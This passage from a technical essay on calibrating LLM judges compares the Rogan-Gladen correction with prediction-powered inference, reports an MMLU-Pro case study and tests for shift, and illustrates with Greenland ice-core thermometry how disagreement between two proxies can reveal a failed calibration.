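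A correction based on few labels also adds noise. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, correcting the raw win rates increased the number of random data splits that put all six models in the right order from 0 to 37 out of 100. With GPT-4.1, the correction reduced that number from 86 to 46, and it helped only when the calibration set grew to 40% of the data.

A laboratory that labels every model separately may therefore have little use for the Rogan-Gladen correction, because it could ignore the judge and average the labels. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction is more precise than that average only if J is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. This threshold assumes unlimited unlabelled answers and a true accuracy of 50%, the conditions that most favour the correction. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat the average,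 although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. The correction is mainly useful because it can use labels from a different model.

### When the judge's errors change with the model

Suppose the judge has sensitivity q₁′ and specificity q₀′ on the new model's answers, but the laboratory still uses the old q₁ and q₀. The new pass rate is θq₁′ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀′). Putting this into the correction and subtracting the true accuracy leaves an error of

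estimate − θ = [θ(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / J

where J is the old value. A low J magnifies this error, because the same mismatch in the numerator produces an error three and a half times as large at a J of 0.2 as at 0.7.

In the full polished-answers example, sensitivity stays at 0.90 while specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and the true accuracy is 0.50. The error is 0.50 × 0.30/0.70 = 0.214, so the corrected estimate is 0.714. This is further from the true accuracy than both the raw pass rate of 0.70 and the 0.657 from f. The formula counts every extra pass as coming from a correct answer, but many come from well-written wrong answers.

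Comparing two models with a shared calibration has a further weakness. The specificity terms cancel in the subtraction, and the estimated difference between models A and B is

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

Since J is positive for any useful judge, the shared correction can never change which model comes first. In the example, the polished model's pass rate is 8 points higher than the plain one's before the correction and 11.4 points higher after it, though the polished model is truly 10 points worse. The uncertainty grows in roughly the same proportion as the difference, so a wrong difference that was statistically significant before the correction will usually still be significant afterwards.

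Enlarging the difference helps when the models are far apart. Suppose J is 0.5 and the judge is harsher on model B than on model A, which lowers B's pass rate by 5 points. If B is truly 30 points better than A, the raw difference is 10 points and the corrected difference is 20, so the correction halves the error. If the models are equally good, the correction doubles the error, from −5 points to −10.

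### Correcting the judge with the new model's own labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption of constant error rates by using labels from the model under test. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe a refined version of the method. The judge grades all of the model's answers, and experts grade a random sample of them. The estimate is

estimate = Ȳ + λ(S̄_rest − S̄_sample)

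Here Ȳ is the share of the sample that the experts call correct, S̄_sample is the judge's pass rate on the same answers, and S̄_rest is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones. As in augmented inverse propensity weighting for short benchmarks, the bracketed term only corrects for chance differences between the sample and the rest. It averages zero over random samples, so for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased however badly the judge errs.

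The choice of λ affects only the precision. Setting it to 1 gives the original form of prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives the plain average of the expert labels. For pass-or-fail verdicts, with n labelled and N unlabelled answers, the most precise choice is

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [(1 + n/N) p(1 − p)]

with J and p measured on the model under test. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the average of the labels. A poor judge then contributes almost nothing, whereas in the Rogan-Gladen correction a J near zero makes the estimate swing wildly. In practice the laboratory estimates λ from the data. With enough labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues show, the result is never less precise than the labels alone.

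Suppose experts label 100 of the polished model's answers, leaving 10,000 unlabelled, and find 53 correct. The judge passes 73 of those 100 and 70% of the rest. Its J on this model is 0.40, so λ is about 0.47 and the estimated accuracy is 0.53 + 0.47 × (0.70 − 0.73) = 0.516. Using the judge's verdicts reduces the variance by about 19%, so the 100 labels give the same precision as about 123 labels without the judge. On the plainer answers of the old regime, where J is 0.70, they would give the same precision as about 200.

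This approach needs a new set of labels for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing labels between models within PPI++ doesn't remove this requirement. If the labels come from model C and the unlabelled answers from model A, the bracketed term no longer averages zero. When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the term averages J(θ_A − θ_C), so λ must equal 1/J to give the right answer. With that value, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

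### How much precision each method gives

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that model the judge's error rates, such as Rogan-Gladen, from methods that don't, such as prediction-powered inference. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the two when both use labels from a random sample of the answers under test. They proved that, for large samples and an imperfect judge, the original prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ with the best λ improves on both, and for pass-or-fail verdicts it reaches the theoretical limit of precision.

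In simulations with 2,000 answers and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen confidence intervals (ranges designed to contain the true value at a stated rate) were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and a tenth of them as labels. The average width of a 90% interval for the win rate was 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the possible range.

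But the comparison with Rogan-Gladen makes the judges look more useful than they were. A plain average of 41 to 49 labels has a 90% interval no more than about 0.26 wide, by a rough calculation, so the judges' verdicts on the other nine-tenths of the votes seem to have added nothing to the PPI++ estimates here.

These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who prefer Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source and leave shifts between them to future work, while Lee and colleagues consider labels from a source with a different share of correct answers, which would bias PPI++. The choice of method depends on whether the laboratory can label a random sample from the new model and, if it can't, on whether the judge's error rates stay the same.

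The Chatbot Arena data weakly suggest that a judge's J may vary with the models it compares. GPT-5.2 had an estimated J of 0.46 when it judged Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.14 when the opponent was Qwen3-235B. Each estimate rests on fewer than 50 labels, so chance could account for much of the difference.

### A reversed comparison on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested shared calibration directly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. The labels came from the answer key, so no experts were needed. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge saw the question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

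A random third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared design treated Qwen as an established model with existing labels and used those labels to correct both models' scores. PPI++ used labels for both models on half of the calibration questions, so the two methods used the same total number of labels. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals for the two corrected estimates.

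| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw difference | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
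| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |
| Law, Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to 0.374) | +0.011 (−0.077 to 0.103) |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 (−0.177 to 0.011) | +0.010 (−0.076 to 0.096) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (0.122 to 0.319) | +0.044 (−0.049 to 0.133) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 (−0.046 to 0.108) | +0.055 (−0.039 to 0.148) |

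In biology, Gemma 3 was almost 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Given this mismatch and a small one in specificity, the bias formula predicts an error of −0.46 in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy. The actual error was larger, with an estimate of 0.244 against a true accuracy of 0.766. Qwen's estimate was also too low, so the error in the gap between the models was smaller than the error in Gemma 3's estimate.

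Fiedler doesn't identify what the judges disliked in Gemma 3's biology answers. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The judges were told to pass reasoning that was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key covers only the final letter, so a judge that rejected a correct letter because of bad reasoning would be counted as wrong.

In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but made it about three times too large, and with Mistral Large as the judge its interval narrowly excluded the true difference. When the judge is this weak on Gemma 3's answers, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, so the overestimate probably came from which questions fell into the calibration third. Both judges' estimates used the same split, so their similar overestimates are not independent evidence against PPI++.

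In mathematics, Gemma 3 and Qwen were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead under both judges, and neither interval for the difference included zero. Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity were each 6 points lower when it judged Gemma 3 than when it judged Qwen. These drops partly cancel in the bias formula, but they still lower Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by about 5 points. PPI++ estimated the difference between the models to be within a point of zero.

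In all eight rows, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw difference was, and its interval excluded the true difference in six. The PPI++ interval excluded it in one. The raw differences were sometimes accurate by luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large overstated the accuracy of both models by about 39 points, and the two errors cancelled.

Fiedler also tried the Rogan-Gladen formula with each model's own labels. This removed the confident reversal in biology, but the interval under Mistral Large ran from −0.635 to 0.528, even with twice as many labels as the shared design.

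### Youden's J as a warning

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a shared correction. J should be reasonably high for each model, because a low value makes the correction unstable, and the difference in J between the models, ΔJ, should be close to zero. A laboratory should report both with confidence intervals, and weaken its claims if J is low or ΔJ is far from zero.

In biology the checks clearly indicated a mismatch. Under Mistral Large, J was 0.382 for Qwen and 0.094 for Gemma 3, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.456 to −0.125. In mathematics J was moderate for both models, between 0.40 and 0.67 across the two judges, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction still gave a confident difference between two equal models. An interval that includes zero can also include a mismatch large enough to matter, especially when the models are nearly tied.

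A more basic problem is that J can stay the same while the bias is large. Suppose sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 on the new model and specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.75. J stays at 0.70, so ΔJ is zero, but the two terms of the bias formula add together instead of cancelling, and the accuracy estimate is 0.05/0.70, or 7 points, too high. Good writing would produce this pattern if it made a judge more lenient towards correct and wrong answers alike. Conversely, if both rates rise by 5 points and half the answers are correct, ΔJ is 0.10 and the bias is zero.

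The two error rates are therefore more informative separately, and Fiedler recommends reporting them too. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's sensitivity was −0.099 to −0.021. This excludes zero, so it would have given the warning that ΔJ did not. For Gemma 4 31B, even this interval narrowly included zero.

All of these checks need labels for the new model's outputs, which removes much of the saving from sharing a calibration. Fiedler suggests that a laboratory can reuse a calibration once it has established that the judge is stable across a set of models. That seems reasonable for further tests of the same models on similar questions, but the earlier checks do not guarantee that the calibration will hold for a later model with a different writing style.

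### How far the MMLU-Pro results generalise

The case study shows that a shared correction can reverse a comparison, but not how often this happens. Fiedler examined biology and mathematics in detail and added law and engineering as supplementary cases. All four subjects involve the same two small models and the same two judges, so the eight rows of the table are far from independent trials.

The choice of models also worked against the shared correction. Fiedler picked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B because they perform similarly, and when two models are nearly equal, dividing their raw difference by J mostly enlarges the judge's error. Comparing a weak model with a much stronger one might have favoured the correction, but it would also have tested the assumption more severely, since answers from very different models may differ more in style.

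The judges were also fairly weak, with J between 0.09 and 0.67. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are instead at least 0.95 on both models, the numerator of the bias formula can't exceed 0.05 and J is at least 0.90, so a shared correction is off by less than 6 points. That may be accurate enough to separate models that are 20 points apart, but not near ties like those in the table. This bound holds only if the judge is that accurate on the new model, which can't be checked with the old labels.

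## What can be detected without new reference judgements

A laboratory with no expert labels for a new model still has the model's answers, the judge's verdicts on them and the labels from earlier models. These data alone can't determine the new model's accuracy, however many new answers the laboratory collects. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and passes 62% of the answers. The accuracy is 0.60 if the judge's specificity is 0.8, but 0.30 if it is 0.5. The counts below are for 100 answers.

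| | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 54 | 27 |
| Wrong and passed | 8 | 35 |
| Correct and failed | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong and failed | 32 | 35 |
| All passed | 62 | 62 |

The laboratory observes only the last row. Any statistic it calculates from the verdicts has the same distribution in both cases, so no test of the verdicts can tell them apart. Recorded inputs such as length or topic don't help if their distribution is also the same in both. The full text may be enough to determine whether an answer is correct, but determining that is the expensive step that the judge replaces.

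*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If every new answer has the same inputs and the same score, either a quarter or three-quarters of the answers could be correct. A procedure that uses only old labels and unlabelled new data receives the same information in both cases, so it must return the same estimate, which is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Every check that works without new labels therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed.

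### Comparing old and new data

The simplest check compares the old and new distributions of scores, or the pass rates if the verdicts are pass-or-fail. In the polished-answers example, the pass rate rises from 62% to 70%, and a test on 500 answers from each regime would detect the change about three times in four. However, if the judge's error rates had stayed the same and the model's accuracy had risen from 60% to 70%, the pass rate would have risen to 69%. The test would therefore flag better answers nearly as often as better-written ones.

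More data makes the test more sensitive to harmless changes. With 100,000 answers from each regime, a difference of half a percentage point in the pass rate is statistically significant. But no amount of data lets the test detect a fall in accuracy and a fall in specificity that cancel out in the pass rate, as they do in the table.

A broader check is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The analyst labels each input as old or new, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random new input as more likely to be new than a random old one. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference, and 1.0 means it separated the two sets perfectly. This needs no reference judgements, because the analyst already knows which set each input came from.

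The classifier can also provide the weights for correcting covariate shift. If the two sets are equally large and c is the estimated probability that a case comes from the new set, each old case gets the weight c/(1 − c). For example, if a kind of answer is twice as common in the new set, c is 2/3 and the weight is 2. The correction works if the recorded inputs overlap and their relation to the truth has stayed the same, but the classifier can be used to check only the overlap.

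### Moving a judge's calibration between subjects

Afrin and Shihab tested these checks on judges that give each answer a probability of being correct. They used eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising. In each trial, they fitted a calibration to 24 answers from one task and applied it to 24 from another. Their main experiment had eight judges and 448 trials, and further judges and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176.

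The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The calibration method was Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters. In 34% of the main transfers, it made the judge's probabilities less accurate.

A classifier separated the old and new question texts with a median AUROC of 1.0. An analyst who rejected every transfer with an AUROC of 1.0 would have rejected at least half of them, probably including many in which the calibration helped. The AUROC is also less informative than it looks, because Afrin and Shihab trained the classifier on about 40 short texts without cross-fitting, in which each text is scored by a classifier trained on other texts. With so few texts and so many different words, a classifier could probably separate even two samples from the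 same task.

Reweighting made no difference, with an average Brier score of 0.362 both with and without it. To find out why, Afrin and Shihab created artificial shifts from the real judges' scores:

| Artificial shift | No reweighting | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change in scores; calibration curve has the wrong shape | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Small change in scores | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
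| Scores unchanged; their relation to correctness reversed | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The first row shows that the reweighting works when its assumptions hold. In the last row the calibration is badly wrong, but comparing old and new scores would not reveal the error. Afrin and Shihab attribute the failure in the real transfers to a lack of overlap, since no old text resembled the new ones enough to be given extra weight. They add that a different representation of the text might give a different result.

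*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (2026) tries such a representation by reweighting on a short structured summary of the features that explain the judge's errors. It argues that matching the full text overloads the method with irrelevant information. In its experiments, the resulting intervals contained the true value at closer to the stated rate when the model, its way of answering or the topic changed. But reweighting on the summary can't correct for a hidden variable that the summary omits.

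Another method that needs no labels assumes that only the share of correct answers has changed, and estimates the new share from the scores. When Afrin and Shihab created that shift, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, but on the real transfers it made the probabilities worse 49% of the time. A method that helps under one kind of shift can do harm under another, and it may not be possible to tell from unlabelled data which kind has occurred.

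The audit's main subject was the accuracy gap, the difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks. Measuring it requires labels from the new task, and a small gap does not guarantee that a calibration will transfer, though people sometimes treat it as a sign that it will. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75, and both figures are right on the old task. On a new task with the same split of scores, 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones could be correct. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, so the gap is zero, but every probability is now wrong by 0.5.

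In the main experiment, the correlation between the gap and the harm done by Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the harm would have given a correlation of 0.44.

A large gap between the average calibrated probability and the fraction of correct answers can prove that a calibration has failed. If the calibrated probabilities average 0.8 on the new task and only 60% of the answers are correct, the average calibration error must be at least 0.2. Afrin and Shihab turned this into a formal test that allows for sampling error, but with 1,024 labels from each task it detected only 13% of the bad calibrations, so a calibration that passes may still be bad.

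### Two thermometers in the Greenland ice

A second proxy can provide evidence that input comparisons can't. Let f₁ and f₂ be calibrated estimates from two proxies for the same quantity. For the averages in a new regime,

E′[f₁ − f₂] = E′[Y − f₂] − E′[Y − f₁]

The right-hand side is the difference between the two mean residuals. If the calibrated averages differ by more than chance would explain, at least one calibration has failed, and we can detect this without any new reference judgements. The two graders, one sensitive to polish and one not, had identical results in the old regime, but their estimates in the new regime are 0.657 and 0.550. The difference correctly indicates a failed calibration, but the true accuracy is 0.50, so both estimates are too high and averaging them doesn't correct the error.

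Climate scientists found such a disagreement in Greenland. A small share of water molecules contain a heavier form of oxygen. These molecules condense more readily, so air loses them as it cools, and snow that forms in colder air contains fewer of them. Researchers report the heavy-oxygen content as δ¹⁸O, its difference from a standard in parts per thousand (‰). Across Greenland today, δ¹⁸O is about 0.67‰ higher for each degree of average temperature. Ice from the coldest part of the last ice age has a δ¹⁸O 6 to 8‰ below that of modern ice, which at this slope implies that Greenland was then 9 to 12 °C colder.

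The temperature of the ice itself is a more direct record. Heat moves through an ice sheet so slowly that the deep ice is still warming from the ice age. Researchers lower a thermometer into a borehole and calculate which history of surface temperatures would have produced the measurements. *Large arctic temperature change at the Wisconsin-Holocene glacial transition* (Cuffey, Clow and colleagues, 1995) used this method to estimate that central Greenland was about 15 °C colder on average during the ice age, and 21 °C colder in the coldest periods. *Greenland palaeotemperatures derived from GRIP bore hole temperature and ice core isotope profiles* (Johnsen, Dahl-Jensen and colleagues, 1995) estimated a warming of 22 °C at the end of the ice age from another borehole.

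In *Temperature, accumulation, and ice sheet elevation in central Greenland through the last deglacial transition*, Cuffey and Clow (1997) calibrated δ¹⁸O against the borehole temperatures. For ice more than 8,000 years old, they found a slope of about 0.33‰ per degree, half the modern geographical slope, which doubles the estimated temperature change. The isotope and borehole methods are not fully independent, because they took the timing of past temperature changes from the isotopes and used the borehole only to set the size of those changes.

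A disagreement between two proxies doesn't show which one is wrong. In this case a third method, based on gases trapped in the ice, gave a similar result to the boreholes. *Impact of precipitation seasonality changes on isotopic signals in polar ice cores* (Krinner and Werner, 2003) reports that both methods indicate Greenland was about 20 °C colder, compared with 10 °C from the isotopes.

The proposed hidden variable is the season in which the snow falls. Snow records the temperature only at the time it falls, but a borehole responds to cold in every season. Suppose summers average −20 °C and winters −40 °C, with equal snowfall, so the snow records an average of −30 °C. If both seasons become 20 degrees colder and 90% of the snow falls in summer, the snow records 0.9 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−60) = −42 °C. The apparent cooling is 12 degrees, although the true cooling is 20.

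*Borehole versus isotope temperatures on Greenland* (Werner, Mikolajewicz and colleagues, 2000) tested this explanation in a climate model that tracks oxygen isotopes. The model's slope across modern Greenland was 0.58‰ per degree, but its slope between the ice age and the present was only 0.23‰ per degree. Simulated ice-age winters had less than a millimetre of precipitation a month. When Werner and colleagues weighted the temperatures by precipitation, the slope over time rose to 0.41‰ per degree and the modern geographical slope was 0.53‰. In the model, the seasonal timing of snowfall therefore explained most of the difference between the two slopes.

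They also examined other explanations. The main sources of Greenland's moisture hardly changed, and cooler tropical seas had only a small effect. A change in the temperature difference between the surface and the clouds mattered somewhat more, but much less than the change in snowfall seasons. One weakness of the model is that its isotope change was about 3‰ smaller than the one in the ice. However, 8 of 13 models in another project also simulated a change in the seasons of ice-age snowfall.

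### Judges that make the same mistakes

The Greenland comparison worked because dry winters affected one thermometer and not the other. If two LLM judges overrate polished answers by the same amount, their calibrated averages will agree and the check won't detect the error. Several recent studies suggest that judges share many of their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average error rate is

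k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, but the human majority disagreed with them on 9.1% of these. Kohli estimates that this would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

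Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But when Kohli sampled ten human verdicts for each item, they were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across three datasets, about twice as many as for the models. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which more than 350 language models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

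Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent.

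Errors in the reference labels could explain part of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and three judges each independently misjudged 4% of the pairs, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels mattered less.

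The correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model averaged only 0.07. A laboratory looking for disagreement might therefore learn more by adding a weaker judge of a different kind than by adding another leading model. The weaker judge's individual verdicts can be poor, because the check compares averages over many answers. But none of these studies measured whether a new regime moves the judges' averages together, so a low correlation on one dataset doesn't guarantee that the judges will disagree when a hidden variable shifts.

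### Changing the style and keeping the answer

A laboratory can also create the shift itself by taking answers that experts have already labelled, changing a feature that should not affect the verdict, and having the judge grade both versions. The expert label still applies to the changed answer if the change leaves its correctness unaffected.

In the polished-answers example, the laboratory would take the wrong answers written in plain prose and polish them. The judge fails 90% of the plain versions but only 40% of the polished ones. Suppose the laboratory can then record polish, which was previously hidden, and finds that 80% of the new model's answers are polished. If correct and wrong answers are polished equally often, the new specificity is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.50. With a pass rate of 0.70, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.70 + 0.50 − 1)/0.40 = 0.50, which is the true accuracy.

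Testing a judge on rewritten answers works only if the laboratory thinks of the right variable and the artificial style affects the judge in the same way as the new model's own style. Someone also has to check that the rewriting has not fixed or introduced a mistake. *Know Thy Judge* shows that such tests can find a serious weakness. It changed the style of harmful answers, and judges missed more of them.

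Some alterations expose errors even without old labels. For example, swapping the order of two answers should not change which one a judge picks as better. If the choice changes in 20% of pairs, one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so the judge's error rate averaged over both orders is at least 10%. The test misses any pair on which the judge is wrong in both orders.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. Two judges that companies use in products had a reliability above 0.95 when they repeated the same test, but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Repeating a test can't reveal this bias, because the same order produces the same mistake. The study found only a small bias towards longer answers, but it tested this with a single set of grading instructions, and the bias could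 be larger with others.

### Holding out one known regime at a time

If the existing labels come from several regimes, they can show how well a calibration transfers among those regimes. The analyst fits the calibration on all regimes but one, measures its error on the one left out, and repeats this for each regime. An ordinary random split puts answers from every regime in both the fitting set and the test set, so it can make a calibration seem to transfer better than it does.

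Afrin and Shihab fitted temperature scaling, a simpler calibration with one parameter that moves all the probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it. When they fitted it on seven tasks and applied it to the eighth, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.251, but it did harm in 17% of cases. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the calibration had mostly removed the judges' overconfidence without making their probabilities very informative.

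The choice of error measure also matters. Platt scaling improved the average Brier score in Afrin and Shihab's single-task transfers. But when it was fitted on the other seven tasks, it cut the share of answers with a probability of at least 0.5 from 74% to 37%, which led to worse decisions about which answers to accept, by their measure. A laboratory that accepts answers above a fixed threshold should therefore test both the probabilities and the resulting decisions on the held-out regime.

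The number of regimes limits the evidence, however many answers each contains. If a new regime were a random draw from the same population as eight known ones, it would have a one-in-nine chance of producing a larger error than any of them. But new regimes are often not random draws. In the short-benchmark study by Bowyer and colleagues, holding out a company's whole family of models barely raised the error, but predicting for models that were better than all the source models raised it about sixfold. So the analyst has to hold out regimes that differ from the rest in the way the next one is likely to.

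### Reporting a range

When none of these checks can determine the judge's error rates, the laboratory can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to a plausible range of rates and report the range of accuracies that results. As long as the pass rate is below the sensitivity, a higher specificity implies a higher accuracy, so the lowest and highest plausible specificities give the lowest and highest accuracies. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a pass rate of 0.62 and a specificity between 0.5 and 0.9, the accuracy lies between 0.12/0.40 = 0.30 and 0.52/0.80 = 0.65. If the sensitivity may also vary from 0.85 to 0.95, the range widens to between 0.27 and 0.69.

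The pass rate narrows the possibilities slightly. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity must be at least 0.38, because a judge with lower specificity would pass more than 62% of the answers even if all of them were wrong. Without another limit on specificity, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.69. A narrower range therefore comes mostly from the assumed limits. Style tests and held-out regimes can help set those limits, but they can't guarantee that the new regime falls within them.

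The laboratory can also calculate how much worse the judge would have to get before a conclusion changed. At a pass rate of 0.62, more than half of the answers are correct if specificity is above 0.66. Someone who thinks polished writing could reduce specificity below that should not accept the conclusion without new labels.

The same calculation would have prevented the mistaken ranking in the polished-answers example. If each model's specificity can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the plain model's accuracy is between 0.30 and 0.65 and the polished model's is between 0.50 and 0.75. These ranges overlap, so the pass rates don't show which model is better.

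## Auditing a calibration with a small sample of reference judgements

When the ranges of plausible accuracy for two models overlap, the laboratory needs some new expert verdicts. A random sample gives a direct estimate of the mean residual, and even a small sample can reveal a large error.

### The test and its sample size

The laboratory draws n answers at random from the new model's output and has experts judge them without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. If r̄ is the average residual (verdict minus calibrated estimate) and s is the standard deviation of the residuals, the test statistic is

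t = r̄ / (s/√n)

If the calibration transfers, t falls between about −2 and 2 in 95% of samples, so a value outside that range counts as a failure. The sample has to be random, because if the experts read only answers that users complained about, the mean residual reflects those answers rather than the model's answers in general.

In the new regime of the polished-answers example, each answer has one of four residuals:

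| Kind of answer | Number per 100 | Calibrated estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passed | 45 | 0.871 | +0.129 |
| Wrong, passed | 25 | 0.871 | −0.871 |
| Correct, failed | 5 | 0.158 | +0.842 |
| Wrong, failed | 25 | 0.158 | −0.158 |

Their mean is −0.157 and their standard deviation is 0.463. The sample size follows from these two numbers. With n answers, the mean residual has a standard error of σ/√n, and the test fails the calibration if the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true bias is b, sample means scatter around b, and 80% of them are no more than 0.84 standard errors closer to zero than b is. To detect the bias 80% of the time, b must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

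n ≈ 7.85 σ²/b²

For the bias of 0.157 this is about 70 answers. A bias of 0.05 with the same spread needs about 670.

The laboratory has to guess σ before it has any new verdicts, and a guess based on the old regime can be too low. The residuals there have a standard deviation of only 0.347, because the grader makes fewer mistakes. Using that figure, the laboratory would plan to sample 38 answers, which would give it only about a 55% chance of detecting the bias of 0.157. A safer guess for a yes-or-no verdict is 0.5, the standard deviation when half the answers are correct and the grader gives no information about which ones.

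The calibration is also an estimate, so if the laboratory fitted it to few old verdicts, error in the fit can make the mean residual differ from zero even if nothing has changed. Landesberg and Narayan allow for this by refitting the calibration several times, leaving out a different part of the old data each time, and adding the resulting variation to the standard error.

### What a pass is worth

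With 20 answers, the test would miss the bias of 0.157 about two times in three. With 70 answers, it would miss a bias of 0.05 about 85% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new system. With a spread of 0.463, the test can reliably detect only biases of at least 0.18 with 50 labels and at least 0.09 with 200.

A confidence interval shows how much bias could remain even when a calibration passes. Suppose 70 answers have a mean residual of −0.03. The calibration passes, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.08, so the calibrated average could still be 14 points too high. To claim that the bias is smaller than 0.05, a laboratory needs the whole interval to lie between −0.05 and +0.05. Even if the true bias is zero, it needs about 900 answers to have an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

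### Groups, and errors that cancel

The mean residual can also be zero because large errors cancel, as they do in the old regime of the polished-answers example. The mean residual there is −0.114 among polished answers and +0.029 among plain ones, which are four times as common. Auditing each style separately would have revealed the weakness before the mix of styles changed.

It would have needed about 135 polished answers to do so with 80% power. Since only a fifth of the old answers are polished, a simple random sample would need nearly 700 answers to include that many. An auditor can use fewer reference judgements by sorting the answers by style first, drawing a fixed number from each group, and weighting the groups by their true shares when calculating the overall mean.

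Auditors can group answers only by recorded features, but the experts read the answers anyway and can note their style, subject or length with little extra work. In the new regime, the mean residual is −0.193 for polished answers and −0.014 for plain ones, which suggests that style is the cause of the error. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest dividing the answers into tenths by the judge's score, which needs no extra recording and can reveal a calibration that is too generous at one end of the scale and too strict at the other.

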